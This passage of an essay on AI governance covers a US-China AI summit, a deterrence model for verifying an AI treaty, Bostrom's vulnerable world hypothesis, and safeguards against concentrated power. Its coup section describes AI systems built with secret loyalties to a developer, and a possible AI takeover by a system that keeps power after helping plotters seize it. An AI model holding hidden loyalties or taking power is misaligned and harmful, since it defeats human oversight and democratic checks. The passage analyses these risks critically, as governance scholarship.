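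Wu's questions remained unanswered after Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that since September the two sides had agreed in principle to explore a mechanism for notifying each other of serious incidents, but that its scope and operation remained unclear. Both governments had used the stronger word "establish" in September, though the newspaper may have been describing the same promise.

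In its account of the meeting, China called for closer coordination on AI safety and for keeping the technology under human control. Trump told the summit that "we have to watch it". But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that he has also said the US opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

The most specific reported result was an agreement between the two presidents that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human being involved. Bessent described it to CNBC, but VOA found no mention of it in any written statement from the talks. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi had publicly agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement covers more decisions, but without a text nobody can say which operations count as major or how involved a human must be.

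Bessent also expected the two countries to exchange advice on testing AI models before release. This would require little of either country and might prevent an accident in one of them, but it could also increase risk. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues of a technology race in which investment in safety can increase the total risk because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

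### Two powers and a large prize

An AI agreement would have only two main parties, the US and China, so it avoids much of what makes climate treaties difficult. Neither country could stay out and expect the other to solve the problem alone, and each has the resources to watch the other closely. But breaking a climate promise saves a country some money on energy, whereas secretly building the best AI might give it a lasting military and commercial advantage.

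A simple calculation shows how this changes what inspectors must achieve. Let V be the value of breaking the agreement undetected, C the cost of being caught, and d the chance of being caught. Cheating pays if (1 − d) × V is greater than d × C, so inspectors can deter it only if:

d > V ÷ (V + C)

If the prize V is 100 and C is 50, a 67% chance of detection is enough. If V is 1,000 and C is still 50, inspectors need more than a 95% chance.

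The danger of a takeover reduces the temptation, because the cheating country would suffer too. Suppose its leaders believe that the secret project has a 10% chance of ending in a takeover, which they value at −5,000:

0.9 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 5,000 = 400

The required chance of detection falls to 89%. If they believe the risk is 20%, the result is −200, and they have no reason to cheat even if nobody could catch them. Convincing both governments that the risk is real could therefore deter cheating as much as better inspections would. This is also a reason to take the UN panel seriously despite its lack of power, if Chinese and American scientists can agree on what it publishes.

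The calculation doesn't account for fear. A government willing to give up the prize may still cheat if it suspects the other side of cheating, since coming second could be worse than having no agreement.

Cold War arms control had mixed results. In 1987 the US and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Inspectors from each country visited the other's bases, and by 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the US left and accused Russia of cheating. Both countries had also joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspections. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its germ weapons programme, employing tens of thousands of people.

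Advanced chips are like missiles, which are large and easy to count, while trained models are more like deadly germs, which a small laboratory can grow. An agreement between the US and China would therefore be most credible if it covered large data centres while these are still necessary. It could not rely on promises about models, which either side could copy and hide.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. But governments can define an incident, choose points of contact and start registering new chips before they agree on a treaty. They would need all three for any later treaty, and none would oblige either country to slow down.

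## How reforms could concentrate power or fail

An agency strong enough to stop every dangerous AI project in the world would itself be dangerous. Its leaders could turn their powers against rivals and citizens, or enforce a rule that did more harm than good.

### Bostrom's urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far we have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do some harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and we couldn't put it back. Nuclear weapons would have been a black ball if anyone could have made a bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

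In outline, Bostrom argues as follows:

1. If the urn contains a black ball and people keep inventing, they will eventually draw it.
2. States can't watch people closely enough to stop every individual or small group that breaks the law.
3. No global authority can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake.
4. Motives vary widely. Many people and states pursue their own interests, and a few people would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves.
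5. Under these conditions a black ball would almost certainly devastate civilisation, which for Bostrom means killing at least 15% of humanity or more than halving world GDP for over a decade.
6. We can't realistically stop all invention or change everyone's motives.
7. General protection therefore requires far stronger policing and global governance.

Nick Bostrom leaves open whether any future technology would by default destroy the civilization that invents it, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that none would. The remedy depends on the type of danger.

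| Danger | Who causes it | Bostrom's example | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy destruction | A few individuals with extreme motives | Home-made nuclear bombs | Nearly perfect policing in every country |
| Tempting destruction | A few powerful states or developers | A nuclear first strike that the attacker would survive, or a race to launch unsafe AI | Global governance |
| Many small harms | Millions of people with ordinary motives | Warming several times stronger than scientists expect | Global governance and ordinary regulation |
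| Accident | Careful developers who misjudge a risk | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution, if every developer shows it |

The policing would have to be nearly perfect because the world has so many people. Suppose that one person in a million would destroy a city if it were easy. In a population of 8 billion, that is 8,000 people. If police stopped 99% of them, 80 cities would still be destroyed. To keep the number below one, police would have to stop about 99.99%.

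Bostrom imagines a system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI alerts officers to suspicious behaviour. He estimates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world GDP. The system would take years to build, but warning of a threat might come only days or hours ahead, so he considers building it early and keeping it on standby. In practice he would start with narrower steps, such as having a few closely monitored companies make all synthetic DNA.

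### Tyranny, mistakes and defence

Bostrom acknowledges that a world government might fall into the wrong hands and never allow the experiments that would reveal a better system, but he deliberately doesn't weigh this danger against the benefits. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that past totalitarian regimes suffered because their subjects could see the prosperity of freer countries. Under a world government, there would be no freer countries to see, and a system that caught every plotter would also catch anyone trying to overthrow the government.

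Universal surveillance might lead to a permanent tyranny, which would itself be an existential catastrophe. Humanity could recover from some of the disasters that meet Bostrom's threshold, so preventing them this way might do more lasting harm than the disasters themselves.

The argument also assumes an unusually competent authority. If the tags identified all 8,000 plotters and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of everyone else, officers would still have to investigate 8 million innocent people, or 1,000 for every plotter. Real programmes have performed much worse. The US government collected records of most Americans' phone calls for years, but in 2014 an official oversight board found no case involving a threat to the country in which the records had made a concrete difference to a counter-terrorism investigation. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that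 technology is making the world more vulnerable, and he too warns against relying heavily on governance.

Better defences may be enough against some dangers. Vaccines and air filters work against natural germs as well as engineered ones, and a software repair protects everyone who installs it. These defences give governments little help in suppressing opposition, and the money spent on them is not wasted even if nobody ever invents a technology that destroys civilization by default. Bostrom supports speeding up such defences but points out that attack may keep the advantage in some fields, as it has with nuclear weapons. Defence is a good first choice where it works, but it would work less well against an AI system that found security flaws faster than people could repair them.

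### How AI could help someone seize power

People who try to seize power illegally have always needed help. In December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many of the soldiers held back, and lawmakers voted against the decree within three hours.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this check, even in established democracies. They consider systems that are better than the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers, and they identify three dangers:

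- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them.
- A developer could build a secret loyalty into a system, which would remain after an army or ministry adopted it.
- A few insiders could keep the most powerful abilities to themselves.

*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (Wiblin, 2025) describes three routes to such a coup. Plotters could take over an existing army, a private group could build its own AI-controlled force, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle checks and balances.

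A company with exclusive access to such a system could start by stealing its competitors' models or sabotaging their training runs. A government could use the system to monitor its citizens. East Germany's secret police employed about 91,000 people, one for every 180 residents, and still couldn't read everything. AI could read every message without relying on employees who might refuse an order or talk to a journalist.

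Several plans for AI safety would concentrate this power further. One joint international project would be easier to inspect than twenty companies, but anyone who wanted to misuse it would need to win over only its leaders, and nobody else would have a comparable system to detect or resist them. Similarly, an official who can shut down a dangerous training run can also shut down a political opponent's computers.

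A coup of this kind could also lead to an AI takeover. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the plotters would have to trust the AI systems they used to seize power, and could hardly use other people to control those systems. A system with aims of its own might then keep the power for itself.

Nobody has attempted such a coup, and the argument depends on abilities that AI may not reach soon. Armies and ministries can also decide how much authority to give AI systems. But if a government puts off this decision until the systems are ready, the people making it may be the ones who would benefit.

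### Who decides what counts as a risk?

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) objects that a small group with unusual values has defined both existential risk and its remedies. It attributes three beliefs to the field's most influential writers: that humans should use technology to become something better, that we should maximise total well-being, and that effects on the far future matter most. Under Bostrom's early definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe, just as extinction would. People who accept this definition have a reason not to consider halting a dangerous technology.

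Cremer and Kemp show that these beliefs are uncommon among philosophers. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the broad family of theories that judge actions by their results. Cremer and Kemp have little evidence about the general public and ask for more surveys.

Cremer and Kemp also warn of response risk, harm caused by the measures people take against a risk. For example, a government might cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. If a war then stopped the spraying for long enough, temperatures would rise very quickly. Emergency powers are another example. Cremer and Kemp cite a study of natural disasters that found more deaths where governments used more emergency provisions, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster. Fear of nuclear war also led the US to let the president alone order a nuclear attack.

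These scholars could answer that they only explore ideas, but Cremer and Kemp reply that a UN secretary-general's report and a British prime minister have already drawn on the scholars' work. A better answer is that concern about extinction doesn't require unusual values. Shulman and Thornley justified large spending on prevention by counting only people alive today, and Cremer and Kemp accept that many moral theories oppose extinction.

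Cremer and Kemp also overstate Bostrom's position when they call universal surveillance his "preferred solution", because he expressly leaves open whether it would be desirable overall. The bans and moratoriums they want researchers to consider carry response risks too. A treaty that limited AI training would need inspectors with access to data centres around the world, which would give power to whoever controlled the inspectors.

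Their own remedy is to put proposals to citizens' assemblies and then to the wider public. They expect ordinary people to reject extreme sacrifices for a distant future. This is plausible, but Bostrom expects the public to demand surveillance after a few attacks. Voters can also support a measure against one danger without noticing that it increases another.

### What replaced Germany's nuclear power

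After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany decided to close all its nuclear power stations, and it shut the last three in 2023. In a 2015 survey, 81% of respondents supported the policy. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019) estimated what it had cost.

*Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022) describes how researchers trained a machine-learning model on data from 2010 to 2019, including power plants' output, fuel prices, demand and the supply of renewable energy. The model predicted each plant's hourly output with and without the nuclear closures. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power, even after the researchers allowed for faster investment in renewables.

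The 2019 paper put the cost of Germany's nuclear phaseout at about $12 billion a year. According to the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*, local air pollution rose by around 12%, and the 1,100 deaths accounted for $8.7 billion of the cost. ACSH, an American advocacy group, reports that extra carbon dioxide accounted for $1.8 billion and higher energy prices for $1.6 billion. The savings on accidents and waste were roughly $200 million a year, or $2 billion under assumptions far higher than those in the literature.

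These figures are uncertain. The final version by Jarvis and colleagues, published in 2022, gave a range of €3 to €8 billion a year, so the first estimate was probably too high. The deaths are statistical estimates, because nobody can identify the victims or observe a Germany that kept its reactors. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, a separate preprint by Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues (2025), attributes 5,800 deaths and 230 million tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions to the whole policy. Spread over the twelve years to 2023, that is about 480 deaths a year, less than half the earlier estimate. The climate damage may also be smaller than it looks, because the EU's permit system caps the total emissions of power stations and factories.

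The benefits are harder to measure, because a very rare accident could do enormous damage. We can ask how likely such an accident would have to be to justify the lowest estimate of the cost:

€3 billion ÷ €100 billion of accident damage = 3% a year, or one accident in 33 years

€3 billion ÷ €1 trillion of accident damage = 0.3% a year, or one accident in 333 years

Nuclear reactors worldwide had two disasters, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in roughly 17,600 reactor-years of operation between 1980 and 2020. At that rate, the ten or so reactors that Germany closed in the 2010s would have a disaster about once every 880 years. The closures therefore look like a mistake even if an accident cost €1 trillion, though only narrowly at that cost. Germany could have avoided much of the harm by closing coal plants first.

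### Testing the safeguards

**Sunset clauses** end a power on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it. They protect a free country from keeping powers through inertia, but they don't restrain a leader who already controls the legislature. The Patriot Act, which the US adopted 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, set end dates for 16 surveillance provisions. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. One of the remaining end dates forced a debate in 2015, and Congress then stopped the bulk collection of phone records. The 1933 law that let Hitler rule by decree also had an end date, four years away, but by 1937 no opposition remained in parliament to vote against renewing it.

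**Divided control** is more useful against a coup. Bostrom suggests a surveillance system that works only if several independent parties permit it. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI developers share their strongest systems with several parties and check them for secret loyalties, and that governments buy critical systems from several suppliers. Suppose that each of five keyholders has a 10% chance of approving an abuse and a 90% chance of approving a legitimate request:

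| Rule | Chance that an abuse goes ahead | Chance that a legitimate request goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One keyholder decides | 10% | 90% |
| Any three of five must agree | 0.9% | 99% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 59% |

The three-of-five rule is better than a single keyholder on both counts, but only if the keyholders decide independently. A president who appoints all five could undo the protection.

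**Judicial review** lets citizens bring complaints to a court, which can stop officials from exceeding their legal powers. It does little about unwise but lawful policies. In 2016, Germany's Constitutional Court largely upheld the nuclear phase-out but required some compensation for the power companies. Judges also depend on others to carry out their orders. South Korea's Constitutional Court removed President Yoon from office in April 2025, but only after soldiers and lawmakers had stopped his attempt to impose martial law.

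**Narrow mandates** limit what an agency may do. Bostrom's argument supports only the power to stop acts that nearly everyone condemns. Without strict limits, officials tend to use a power for new purposes. In 2008 a council in southern England used a surveillance law to follow a family it suspected of lying about their address to get a school place. But a narrow mandate can make a mistake like Germany's more likely, because an agency responsible only for nuclear safety has no reason to count deaths from coal.

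**Published evidence** helps with that problem. A government that had to publish the expected deaths from replacement power would have found it harder to close the reactors before the coal plants. But some evidence about AI or biological weapons would help attackers, so officials would have to show it to outside reviewers with security clearance instead. These reviewers should not work for the agency or the companies it regulates, since either could capture them.

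**Rights of exit** let people or states leave an authority that treats them badly. Around 3 million people left East Germany before its government built the Berlin Wall in 1961 to stop them. But states can also use a right of exit to escape a treaty against a dangerous technology. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state withdraw with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Letting people emigrate is therefore much safer than letting states withdraw from an AI treaty and keep their data centres.

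### One authority or many?

Elinor Ostrom argued in 2009 that cities, regions and countries should act on climate change without waiting for a global authority. They can try different policies and copy the ones that work, and a bad policy does limited damage. If one city's carbon tax fails, the others still cut emissions. Rival centres of power can also resist a would-be dictator.

This works for climate change because a defector only adds to the total. It is much riskier if one defector can cause a catastrophe alone. Suppose that each centre independently has a 2% chance of releasing a catastrophic AI system:

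Five centres: 1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10%

Fifty centres: 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

Bostrom calls a related problem the unilateralist's curse. Even if all the centres mean well, the one that most underestimates the danger may act, and the more centres there are, the more likely one of them is to make that mistake.

However, many countries could enforce the same limit on dangerous training runs without handing power to a single authority. Inspectors could come from several countries, with no world police force. Nuclear inspection already works roughly like this. Inspectors report violations, and governments decide how to respond. The inspectors have no army that could be misused, but they also could not stop North Korea from developing nuclear weapons.
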